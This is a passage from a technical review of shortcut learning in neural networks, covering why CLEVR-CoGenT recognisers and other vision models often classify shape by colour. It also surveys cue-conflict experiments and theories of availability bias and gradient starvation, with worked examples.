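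After enough training steps, the detector would hardly ever output "brown rubber cylinder", even if its internal features correctly represented the object as both brown and a cylinder. It would instead pick a class that had training examples, such as "brown rubber cube" or "red rubber cylinder", and get either the shape or the colour wrong. Part of the error in condition B would then come from how the designers defined the classes.

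This handicap fits the other results about as well as a colour shortcut does:

- Fine-tuning on B supplies examples of brown cylinders but none of brown cubes, so training now pushes down the scores for brown cubes and the system fails in A.
- Fine-tuning on both conditions, or training on ordinary CLEVR, supplies examples of all 48 classes.
- A separate shape network presumably needs only three classes, cube, cylinder and sphere, and condition A has plenty of examples of each.

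If the detector had no class for brown cylinders, it had to mislabel them, but it could have got either the colour or the shape wrong. If it also supplied the colours for the greyscale version, the greyscale result implies that it must nearly always have got the colour right, and so labelled a brown cylinder "brown cube" rather than "red cylinder". Colour would then have counted for more than shape, even if missing classes forced the error. The result doesn't show whether the network had failed to learn the difference between cubes and cylinders, or had learned it and given it too little weight.

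### Which design the CoGenT experiment used

The paper describes its recogniser in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, Mask R-CNN predicts colour, material, size and shape, and a second network predicts pose and coordinates. The supplement's 48 classes do not include size, so at least the size column of the table must come from something other than the class. For the CoGenT experiments, Yi and colleagues describe fine-tuning an "attribute recognition network", which sounds more like a second network than like the detector.

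The documentation for the released code, *Neural-Symbolic Visual Question Answering (NS-VQA)* (2018), describes a two-stage design in which the detector finds the objects and a separate attribute network then extracts their attributes and produces the table. If the CoGenT version worked this way, the 48 classes would not have determined the shape labels, and the output-layer explanation would be much weaker.

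But the documentation covers only ordinary CLEVR. It explains how to train both networks on CLEVR-mini, a set of 4,000 images, and gives no steps for CoGenT or the greyscale shape network. It therefore does not show which design produced the 63.9%.

Even without knowing the design, a researcher could find out what went wrong fairly easily by running the recogniser on the validation images of condition B and comparing its table with CLEVR's own record of each scene, object by object. If the recogniser used a pure colour shortcut, it would get the colours right and swap cubes with cylinders. If it was missing classes and weighed colour and shape equally, it would make a mixture of shape and colour errors. The published results for CoGenT are accuracies on questions, which do not separate these errors.

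### What similar models suggest about the control

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) comes closest to providing the missing control. Its system, NS-CL, also detects objects and runs a program on them, but it learns what "red" and "cube" look like from questions and answers instead of from labelled objects.

NS-CL computes one set of features for each object from the colour image. A separate operator for each attribute then maps these features into that attribute's space. In the shape space, each of the three shapes has a vector, and NS-CL scores an object as a cube by how closely the direction of the object's vector matches that of the "cube" vector. NS-CL has no "brown cylinder" class that could lack examples.

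When the researchers trained NS-CL directly on condition A, it still learned to classify shapes by colour and did poorly in B, though they give no accuracy for this version. This result shows that a model can learn the shortcut without joint classes, even if it has a separate operator for shape. TbD provides similar evidence, since its "cube" module has no joint classes either, yet TbD failed to identify the shape of most objects with pairs from B. Neither model is an exact substitute for the control, because in both the shape component uses image features that are shared with other attributes.

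The researchers got NS-CL to work by pretraining and freezing the attribute operators, so that the system learned only the concept vectors and the translation of questions from condition A. Accuracy was then 98.8% in A and 98.9% in B. If the shape operator has already learned to discard colour, the vector for "cube" cannot come to mean "blue or brown", whatever the training images show. As in the NS-VQA version with a recogniser trained on ordinary CLEVR, the component that extracts shape had apparently learned to do so on other data, and training the rest of the system on condition A did little harm.

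Full separation seems to help somewhat. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) started from a model with one image encoder for all its sub-tasks and gave each group of sub-tasks its own encoder, though every encoder still received colour images. On CoGenT's unseen pairs, this raised accuracy by 12% on questions that ask for a shape and 7% on questions that ask for a colour. This fits the results of Camposampiero and colleagues, whose separate networks helped but remained far from perfect.

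A separate shape network that sees colour would therefore probably have scored higher than 63.9% in condition B, but well below 98.4%. Yi and colleagues' diagnosis is likely mostly right, although some of their improvement with greyscale images may be due to using a separate network.

### NS-VQA when colour is a weaker cue

*Super-CLEVR* rebuilds NS-VQA and tests the same architecture under a different link between colour and shape. Li and colleagues replaced CLEVR's three shapes with 21 vehicle models in five categories, such as cars and aeroplanes, and kept the eight colours. Their recogniser has a detector followed by a separate attribute network, as in the released code. They supplied correct programs, so errors in translating the questions could not affect the answers.

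They made three versions of the data. In one, colours are random. In another, vehicles of the same category have different colour distributions, so a truck tends to have other colours than a sedan. In the third, vehicles within a category share a distribution, but the categories differ. NS-VQA's accuracies were:

| Trained on | Tested on random colours | Tested on colours that differ within categories | Tested on colours that differ between categories |
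|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 92.8% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Colours that differ within categories | 90.1% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Colours that differ between categories | 91.6% | 90.7% | 92.2% |

These results are the opposite of what a colour shortcut would produce. The models that could have learned a link between colour and shape lost at most 1.6 points when that link changed, while the model trained on random colours, which had no link to learn, lost 14 to 15.

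Li and colleagues attribute these larger losses to the changed colour–shape pairs, but surface texture is a more likely cause. In a different experiment, they trained NS-VQA on vehicles without textures and tested it on vehicles with random textures. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 79.7%, a drop close to the losses in the first row. For the other four systems, the corresponding scores agree to within a point. The two versions with uneven colours may therefore have had textured vehicles, while the version with random colours did not.

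The other two rows show that NS-VQA does not always read shape from colour. The result probably differs from CoGenT's because the colour rule is less reliable in training. In CoGenT's condition A, colour separates cubes from cylinders perfectly, whereas Li and colleagues gave each vehicle only a probability of having each colour. With 21 equally common vehicles and eight colours, a network that used colour alone could identify at most 8 in 21, or 38%. It could do better by first recognising the category and then using colour to distinguish, for example, a truck from a sedan. But even in the version that most favours this strategy, changing the colours lowered NS-VQA's accuracy by less than a point.

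## Experiments in which colour and shape predict the label equally well

In CoGenT's condition A, a network can tell cubes from cylinders by colour or by geometry, and the results for NS-VQA and TbD suggest that their networks mostly used colour. CoGenT is poorly suited to studying which cue a network uses, because its spheres come in every colour and its questions involve several steps. Researchers have therefore built simpler datasets in which either cue alone gives the right label for every training image. They then test the network on images in which the cues conflict and see which cue its answers follow.

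Suppose the training images show red squares labelled 1, green ellipses labelled 2 and blue triangles labelled 3. The labels could stand for either the colours or the shapes. If the trained network labels a red ellipse 1, it has used colour, and if it labels it 2, it has used shape.

### Four equally good cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation predicted the label equally well. They used dSprites, a set of small images that each show one flat shape on a black background, and added colours. Each cue had three values, which makes 81 combinations. The training images contained only the three combinations in which all four cues indicated the same label. Position varied at random, so it did not predict the label.

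They measured an *unbiased accuracy* for each cue, which is the share of answers that match that cue, with all 81 combinations counting equally. If *N* is the number of combinations, then

unbiased accuracy for a cue = (1/*N*) × Σ P(answer = label given by that cue),

where the sum runs over all combinations. A network that always follows colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape give the same label in a third of the combinations. Random guessing also gives 33.3%. No network can score 100% for two cues, since it can match only one of them when they disagree.

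Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them by attention. They trained each ten times from different starting weights. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored 33.3% for each of the other three cues.

ResNet20 was less extreme and also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. It cannot have used them much, because a high score for colour limits the scores for other cues. For example, a network that scores 95% for colour can score at most 38% for shape, which is the third of combinations in which the two cues agree plus the 5% in which the network does not follow colour.

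The same test on photographs of faces gave a less clear-cut result. The networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age, but no cue dominated. None of the three could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on faces whose cues agreed, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, which the test cannot score.

### Without colour, the networks used scale

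Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on images in which colour varied at random while shape, scale and orientation still predicted the label. These networks relied mainly on scale, not shape.

A network that cannot use colour will not necessarily use shape, because it may find another shortcut. The greyscale version of NS-VQA did well in condition B, but CoGenT ties neither size nor material to shape, so geometry was almost the only reliable cue left. If the cubes in condition A had all been large and the cylinders all small, a greyscale network might have learned to name shape from size. It would still have scored well in B if the sizes there had stayed the same. Showing that a network uses shape therefore requires images in which the other cues, not just colour, predict a different label from shape.

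### How easily a network learns each cue

One explanation for these results is that some cues are easier to learn. A cue's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the training label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Because every cue in this design is equally predictive, availability is the obvious candidate to explain any consistent preference.

Scimeca and colleagues estimated how hard each cue is to learn by training versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of parameters (adjustable weights). For each cue, they looked for the smallest version that could learn the labels with a training error below 1%. The smallest version had about 1,200 parameters for colour and about 17,600 for shape. Even their largest network, with 273,000 parameters, did not fully learn orientation.

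They also measured each cue's *basin of attraction*, the region of starting weights from which training leads to a network that relies on that cue. They first trained a network to follow one cue, using images in which only that cue gave the right label. Then they shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the original images, in which all the cues agree. The further they could shift the weights before the network stopped following its cue, the larger the basin. Networks that followed colour still did so after large shifts, while the others gradually switched to colour.

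| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank by network size | Rank by basin of attraction | Rank by use in ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Colour is easiest and orientation hardest by both measures, but the measures differ on scale and shape. The size estimate matches the networks' behaviour whether or not colour was available. The basin test may be less reliable because it starts from particular trained networks. For instance, if the shape network had larger weights than the scale network, a shift of the same length would disturb it less.

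### What remains of shape inside the network

A network's answers do not show whether it has lost the information about shape or still has it but does not use it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for that information inside the network. They created images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, then trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of these images in which two of the three features each predicted the label perfectly.

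After training, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to identify the shape, colour or texture from the network's internal activity. These features were uncorrelated in the images used for the decoder, so it could not infer shape from colour.

When colour and shape both predicted the label, the decoder could identify colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but was considerably worse at identifying shape. When shape and texture both predicted the label, it was better at identifying shape than texture. The order was the same for ResNet-50 and for untrained networks with random weights, where colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer.

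In some layers, the decoder identified shape less accurately after training than before, even though shape predicted every training label. Training had therefore removed some, but not all, of the information about shape.

A decoder of this kind could help settle whether NS-VQA's recogniser had failed to learn the difference between cubes and cylinders or had given it too little weight. If the decoder could tell the two shapes apart in condition B, the recogniser had encoded the difference.

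However, how strongly a network represents a feature does not reliably show how much the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. In one experiment the network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its internal activity. Decoding accuracy is a different measure from variation, but it should also be paired with a test of the network's answers.

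### Colour or shape as the goal of an agent

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In an earlier study, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, which suggested they had learned to seek the colour. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

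Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test. The agents received a shrunken version of the image, in which the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

For each experiment, the researchers usually trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that set the starting weights and the mazes. Most agents again went to the yellow gem instead of the red line, though several showed no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others to the gem.

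Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this variation to how computers store colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is high in red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line from the red values alone or the green values alone, and the seed influences which it learns. An agent that relies on green cannot see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem.

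To test this, the researchers gave agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a green line and a red one. The agents' preference in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The rest is unexplained. An agent that relies on red can detect both the yellow gem and the red line, so something else, possibly shape, must decide between them. The researchers also tested agents trained on a red line, which is visible only in the red values. About half of these agents pursued a yellow line and half a red gem when offered both, and the researchers could not explain why.

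Because results vary between seeds, an experiment with few runs can miss uncommon behaviours. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A behaviour that rare would be absent from all ten runs of an experiment about 98% of the time, and one that occurs in a tenth of networks would be absent about 35% of the time. The ten runs by Scimeca and colleagues are enough to show that networks typically rely on colour, but not that they always do.

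### A harder colour rule

These agents could find their goal from just one of the three colour values, which makes colour an unusually easy cue. In CoGenT, a network has to combine the values to tell the cube colours from the cylinder colours. Cubes can be blue or yellow, which are roughly opposite in all three values, and cylinders can be red or cyan, which are also opposites.

Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, also used a colour rule in which no single value separated the classes. Horizontal rectangles were red or blue, and vertical ones were green or magenta. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T, ten times each from random weights.

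All four networks still learned to classify by colour. They scored at or near 100% on coloured squares, which have no orientation, and 50%, the chance level, on grey rectangles. When the researchers swapped the colours between the classes, much as CoGenT does between its conditions, accuracy measured by shape fell to nearly zero. The results were similar with the letters L and T as the shapes.

Jarvers and Neumann then tested whether the networks could learn shape by training them on grey images only. VGG-19 reached 98% on the rectangles and 84% on the letters. ResNet-50 reached 76% on the rectangles but failed to learn the letters, and both transformers stayed at 50% on everything. The networks therefore followed colour for different reasons. VGG-19 did so even though it could have used shape, while the transformers had no workable alternative, at least with these images and this training.

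One small convolutional network was an exception. Neighbouring positions in the image compete for activation in this network, which suppresses uniform areas and strengthens distinctive ones such as edges. After training on coloured rectangles, it classified 87% of grey rectangles correctly and classified 69% of rectangles with swapped colours by shape. A preference for colour is therefore common but not inevitable. However, the competition made the network less accurate than an ordinary one on some of the training tasks.

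### Networks that start from photographs

Most practical recognisers start from a network pretrained on photographs, where shape is often a useful cue. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested whether this pretraining stops a network from learning colour. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on five categories of figures made of small patches. In one experiment, each category had its own shape and colour.

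The network then performed at chance when shape was the only cue. Of 25 people who learned the same categories, 12 relied on shape and 13 on colour, so colour can attract humans too. When the researchers removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, making colour the more reliable cue, the number of people who relied on shape fell to seven.

Pretraining designed to favour shape helped only partly. Malhotra and colleagues used a network pretrained on photographs repainted in unrelated styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the category. This network used shape more than the ordinary network did, but still relied heavily on colour and the other non-shape cues, and favoured them whenever they were more predictive. This held even when the researchers froze all but the last layer. Similarly, TbD's modules learned to find cubes by colour, although they worked from the fixed features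 of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

Pretrained networks can favour shape without further training. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, a picture of an object and two possible matches, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. Inception's features for the object were closer to those for the shape match in 68% of cases with images from psychology experiments and 97% with photographs from the web. Across 15 networks that differed only in their random seed, the strength of this preference varied noticeably, although their accuracy was almost identical.

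Ritter and colleagues also fed Inception's features into a second network that learned to label new objects from one example each. The second network's preference for shape closely matched that of the particular Inception network supplying its features. This is direct evidence that a recogniser can pass its preference for one cue over another to a later component, though here the preference was for shape.

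Further training probably explains why Malhotra's results differ from Ritter's. Ritter's matching test compared the features Inception had learned from ImageNet, where colour alone rarely identifies the category, without further training. Malhotra's network then learned from images in which colour alone was enough to identify the category.

Vision-language models offer a more recent counterexample. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude examples of two invented categories, such as a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep". They then asked the models about objects that combined features of both, such as a yellow cube. On average, the models moderately favoured shape over colour, and more so when the examples were pictures instead of descriptions.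 With descriptions, the models leaned towards whichever feature was mentioned first.

These effects varied in size between models and tasks. The models learned the categories from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, so the result does not show what they would learn from thousands of training images in which colour predicts shape.

### Simple images and perfect correlations

The images in most of these experiments make colour especially easy to use. A dSprites figure has one uniform colour on a black background, so a single pixel inside it identifies the colour. In CLEVR, shading, reflections and a grey background make colour less obvious, and each shape in condition A has at least four colours instead of one. Shape may also be harder to learn in CLEVR, because its three-dimensional objects look different from different angles. The parameter counts for dSprites therefore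 cannot be carried over to CLEVR, although colour and shape may rank in the same order.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that cue conflicts show which cue a network follows when two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network that follows colour on every conflicting image might still use shape when the colour is unclear.

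Perfect correlations are rare in real data. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen let one feature predict the label perfectly while a second matched the label in 10% to 90% of images. The second feature was generally no easier to decode after training than in an untrained network, except for a slight gain at 90%. This fits the results on *Super-CLEVR*, where colour was only loosely linked to vehicle type and NS-VQA hardly used it.

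A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with strings of ones and zeros instead of images. Their network relied more on an easy feature that agreed with the label 80% of the time than on a hard feature that agreed 90% of the time. The hard feature required comparing two digits.

A network's reliance on a shortcut also depends on when in training the correlation is present. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment with four shapes and four textures, in which shape determined the correct label but texture was also highly predictive. When shape and texture indicated different labels, a small convolutional network trained in the usual way was right on only 6% of images and chose the texture's label on 88%. Starting training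 with random textures raised accuracy on these images to 81%, while accuracy on images whose cues matched fell by less than two points. Degrading the early images while leaving texture predictive worked less well.

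## Theories of why networks often prefer colour

A network could learn every shape label in condition A from geometry alone, so the labels do not explain why training so often produces networks that rely on colour. In the dSprites experiments, a network needed far fewer parameters to learn colour than shape. But a network large enough to learn both cues could use both, so a theory has to explain why networks use the easier cue instead of the harder one. Most theories concern problems much simpler than CLEVR, with two classes and two cues, because the mathematics is more manageable.

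### How availability can outweigh predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could change a cue's availability without changing its predictivity. Each example begins as two numbers, *z*₁ for the shortcut and *z*₂ for the core feature, which the network is meant to use. Applied to CoGenT, *z*₁ could stand for colour and *z*₂ for shape, where a positive *z*₂ means a cube and a negative *z*₂ means a cylinder.

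Both numbers vary randomly, around a positive mean μ for cubes and around −μ for cylinders, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A cue's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, so it rises with μ. For example, a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%.

The researchers then combine the two numbers into the network's input *x*, a list of 100 values:

*x* = *a*₁*z*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂*w*₂

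Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are random directions of length 1, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are amplification factors. Raising *a*₁ makes colour a larger part of the input but no more reliable.

Even an ideal classifier would make some use of colour here, because two noisy cues together give better guesses than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore scored each network's reliance on a scale from −1 (only the core feature) to 1 (only the shortcut) and subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier:

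shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

When both cues had a predictivity of 90%, the networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks had little of it, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it. The networks' preference also depended on how deeply each cue was buried. When the researchers buried one cue under several random nonlinear transformations, the networks preferred the less deeply buried one.

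They also tested a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each object encoding one of the two numbers. The square covered 400 pixels, under 1% of the image, while the circle covered between one and five times as many. The network relied more on the circle as its size increased. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if the square was more predictive.

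This test suggests one reason why networks might prefer colour in CLEVR. An object's colour fills its whole visible surface, whereas the difference between a cube and a cylinder shows mainly at the edges and in the shading. However, both cues in the test were colours, so it does not compare colour with shape.

### Why linear networks differ from ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the bias mathematically. A very wide network behaves approximately like a *kernel method*, which predicts by comparing each new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. They used this approximation to calculate how the learned function responds to a small change in one cue's amplification.

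In a linear network, the learned function has only one possible pattern. Slightly amplifying a cue scales the function's outputs but does not change its pattern, so by this measure there is no availability bias. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the function has two patterns, and amplifying a cue changes the balance between them. Hermann and colleagues proved that this network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product *a*μ.

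Because of this product, greater availability can make up for lower predictivity. Suppose shape is right 90% of the time (μ = 1.28) and colour 85% (μ = 1.04). The network then prefers colour if colour is amplified at least 1.24 times as much as shape. If colour is right only 60% of the time (μ = 0.25), it must be amplified about five times as much as shape.

The theorem is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. The difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The proof also assumes low noise and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation.

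### Gradient starvation, with a worked example

The kernel analysis describes only what a network has learned by the end of training. *Gradient starvation* is an explanation of how colour keeps the network from learning shape during training. Training changes the network's weights in proportion to its remaining errors. If learning colour removes those errors first, little error is left to drive the learning of shape.

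Suppose a linear model receives two signals for each object. The colour signal is +3 for cube colours and −3 for cylinder colours, and the shape signal is +1 for cubes and −1 for cylinders. Both signals are always right in training. The model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

score = *u* × colour signal + *v* × shape signal

It then gives "cube" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Both weights start at zero, so this probability is initially 0.5 for every object. At each training step, with a learning rate of 1, each weight grows by the size of its signal times the error, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct label.

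The first error is 0.5, so *u* becomes 1.5 and *v* becomes 0.5. A cube now scores 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, which gives "cube" a probability of 0.993. The error falls to 0.007, so the shape weight grows by only 0.007 in the second step. Without the colour signal, the score after the first step would have been 0.5 and the error 0.378, so the shape weight would have grown 56 times as much in the second step.

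| Training steps | Shape weight without colour | Shape weight with colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 4.59 | 0.70 |

After ten steps with both signals, the model gives a brown cylinder a 99% probability of being a cube, because what it has learned about shape is still far too little to outweigh colour.

This model favours colour even though it is linear, whereas Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks. The difference comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues used noisy cues, so one particular weighting gave the best predictions, and a linear model could compensate for a doubled signal by halving its weight. In the example, both cues predict the label perfectly, so many weightings fit the training data, and gradient descent reaches one that favours the larger signal. The cubes and cylinders of condition A are closer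 to the example than to the noisy data.

Colour's head start shrinks when colour predicts the label less reliably. If colour matches the label with probability *p*, the first step changes the colour weight by 1.5 × (2*p* − 1) and the shape weight by 0.5, so colour leads only if *p* is above two thirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses this comparison as its condition for a bias towards the simpler cue. In its experiments with a linear model, the learned behaviour changed at the predicted boundary.

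### Evidence for starvation

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), which showed that frequent features can slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning roughly that the same examples contain both. The proof applies to very wide networks trained on two classes with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

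They also showed the effect in a small network that had to separate two curved groups of points. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that horizontal position alone was just enough to separate the groups, the network ignored vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard forms of regularisation changed this.

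One well-known test used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the test images reversed the link between colour and label found in the training images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0% on the test, close to the maximum of 75%, which was limited by deliberately mislabelling some images.

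Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, which discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The new network had still learned colour, since it did as badly as the ordinary network on coloured images with no digit. But it was less confident about colour, so the digit could outweigh it.

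This supports the idea that ordinary training left useful shape information unlearned. It does not show that availability alone made the network prefer colour, because colour was also the better cue in training. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the images, depending on the subset, while the digit matched it in only 75%. The researchers also used the test condition to choose their settings.

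### A shortcut the network does not need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether a model would use a shortcut even without these advantages. In the problems they studied, a simple linear rule based on the true feature always predicts the label correctly, while the shortcut is right only most of the time.

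Suppose shape and colour each take one of two values, and a few cubes have the cylinders' usual colour and vice versa. The *maximum-margin classifier*, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, then uses only shape. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two reasons why networks trained in practice still use colour.

One theory is geometric. Real objects of the same class vary, and the more examples a classifier has to separate by shape, the larger the weights it needs. It can need smaller weights overall if it uses colour for the majority of examples, which follow the colour rule, and only enough shape to handle the few exceptions. If *r* is the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all examples, the weight on colour is at least 1 − 2√*r*.

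For example, if *r* is 0.04, the colour weight is at least 0.6. Swapping an object's colour then changes its score by at least 1.2. The objects nearest the boundary have a margin of 1, so the swap makes the model misclassify them. As exceptions become rarer, *r* shrinks and the colour weight approaches 1. The cubes and cylinders of condition A are the limiting case because none of them breaks the colour rule.

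The other reason is statistical and applies even when the geometry gives colour no advantage. The first training steps average over all examples, so they increase the weight on any cue that usually matches the label, and they increase it more when the cue is more reliable. Later steps could correct this, but by then the errors are small, so the weights change slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that colour's influence relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. Halving the influence left after 1,000 steps would therefore take about a million steps.

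To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made a dataset with equal numbers of images that followed and broke a shortcut, then duplicated the images that followed it until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new shapes to separate, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the shortcut, with handwritten digits and with small photographs.

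### Does more data help?

Several papers from 2026 examine when a network might move from the shortcut to the core feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression. The total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the model's rule, plus the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions for all *N* training labels. A more complicated rule reduces this total only if it saves more bits on corrections than it adds to the description of the rule.

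Suppose the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule but always predicts the right label. If colour is right 90% of the time, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode with the colour rule and none with the shape rule, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after about 21,000 images. If colour is right 99% of the time, the difference is only 0.08 bits per label, and it takes about 124,000 images. If colour is always right, as it is for the cubes and cylinders of condition A, the colour rule gives the shorter description for any number of images.

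On coloured digits, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data much as this theory predicts.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a two-layer ReLU network without treating it as a kernel method. In their data, the true label depends on whether two input values differ, so neither value predicts it alone. A third value usually matches the label. The network learns this third value first, and its growing reliance on that value then suppresses learning of the other two.

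When exceptions to the shortcut are extremely rare, the network gets nearly all of them wrong, even with as much data as it would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. If they instead make up a constant share of the data, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

### Training as a game between cues

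In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that networks learn the features with the most variance first. They coloured handwritten digits so that 90% of the digits 0–4 were red and 90% of the digits 5–9 were green. The difference between red and green images explained 25.43% of the variation in pixel values, while the difference between digits 0–4 and digits 5–9 explained 16.61%.

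These figures overstate the digits' importance. Most low digits are red and most high digits are green, so the average low digit differs from the average high digit in colour as well as form. If the two classes are equally common, this colour difference alone would account for about 0.8² × 25.43% = 16.3% of the variation, nearly the whole figure for digits. The digits' form probably explains less than 1%, so the two percentages greatly understate colour's advantage.

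Li, Gai and Zhang model the rest of training with evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. Each training image is a player whose strategy is to strengthen either a part of the network that detects colour or a part that detects the digit. The payoff is how much this reduces the loss for that image. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few images switch strategies at random.

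In this model, the result depends on how many images the network uses for each update. If it uses all of them, colour's early lead sustains itself and every image ends up with the colour strategy. If it uses small random batches, some will contain mostly images with the digit strategy, which can then spread and eventually take over.

In their experiment, the internal gradients of a network trained on all images at once separated the images by colour, while those of a network trained in batches of 128 separated them by digit. Test accuracy was 97.10% and 98.06% respectively. The test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so these scores are weak evidence of how the networks would perform if the colours were swapped. But colour alone would have given only 90%, so even if every error fell on the images that broke the colour rule, the first network got at least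 71% of those images right. It had therefore learned a good deal about the digits too.

Small batches are unlikely to protect a network in condition A. Most networks are already trained with them. In the coloured-digit data, a tenth of the images could not be classified by colour, and Li, Gai and Zhang attribute the random switching to the difficulty of fitting such images. Condition A does not create this difficulty, because every cube and cylinder in it can be classified by colour.

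### Where the predictions differ

Under all these accounts, networks should rely strongly on colour when colour and shape are both perfect cues and colour is easier to use. The accounts differ more when colour is a weaker cue, and the table shows what each implies in two such cases. The entries for small coloured areas are mostly inferences, since only Hermann and colleagues varied a cue's size in the image.

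| Account | Colour is less reliable than shape | Colour covers few pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | Colour can still win if it is available enough | Reliance on colour falls |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Reliance falls as exceptions become common, and fades slowly during training | Reliance falls, because a weaker signal needs a larger weight |
| Marty and colleagues | Colour wins with few images, shape with many | Little change if the colour rule stays equally simple |
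| LaBonte and Muthukumar | The network learns colour first and probably shape later, but keeps both | No direct prediction |
| Li, Gai and Zhang | Small batches favour shape in the long run | Colour loses its early lead |

One could test the claims in the last column with a version of CoGenT in which every object is grey except for a small coloured patch. If networks then named shapes correctly in condition B, the size of the coloured area would matter more than the simplicity of the rule.

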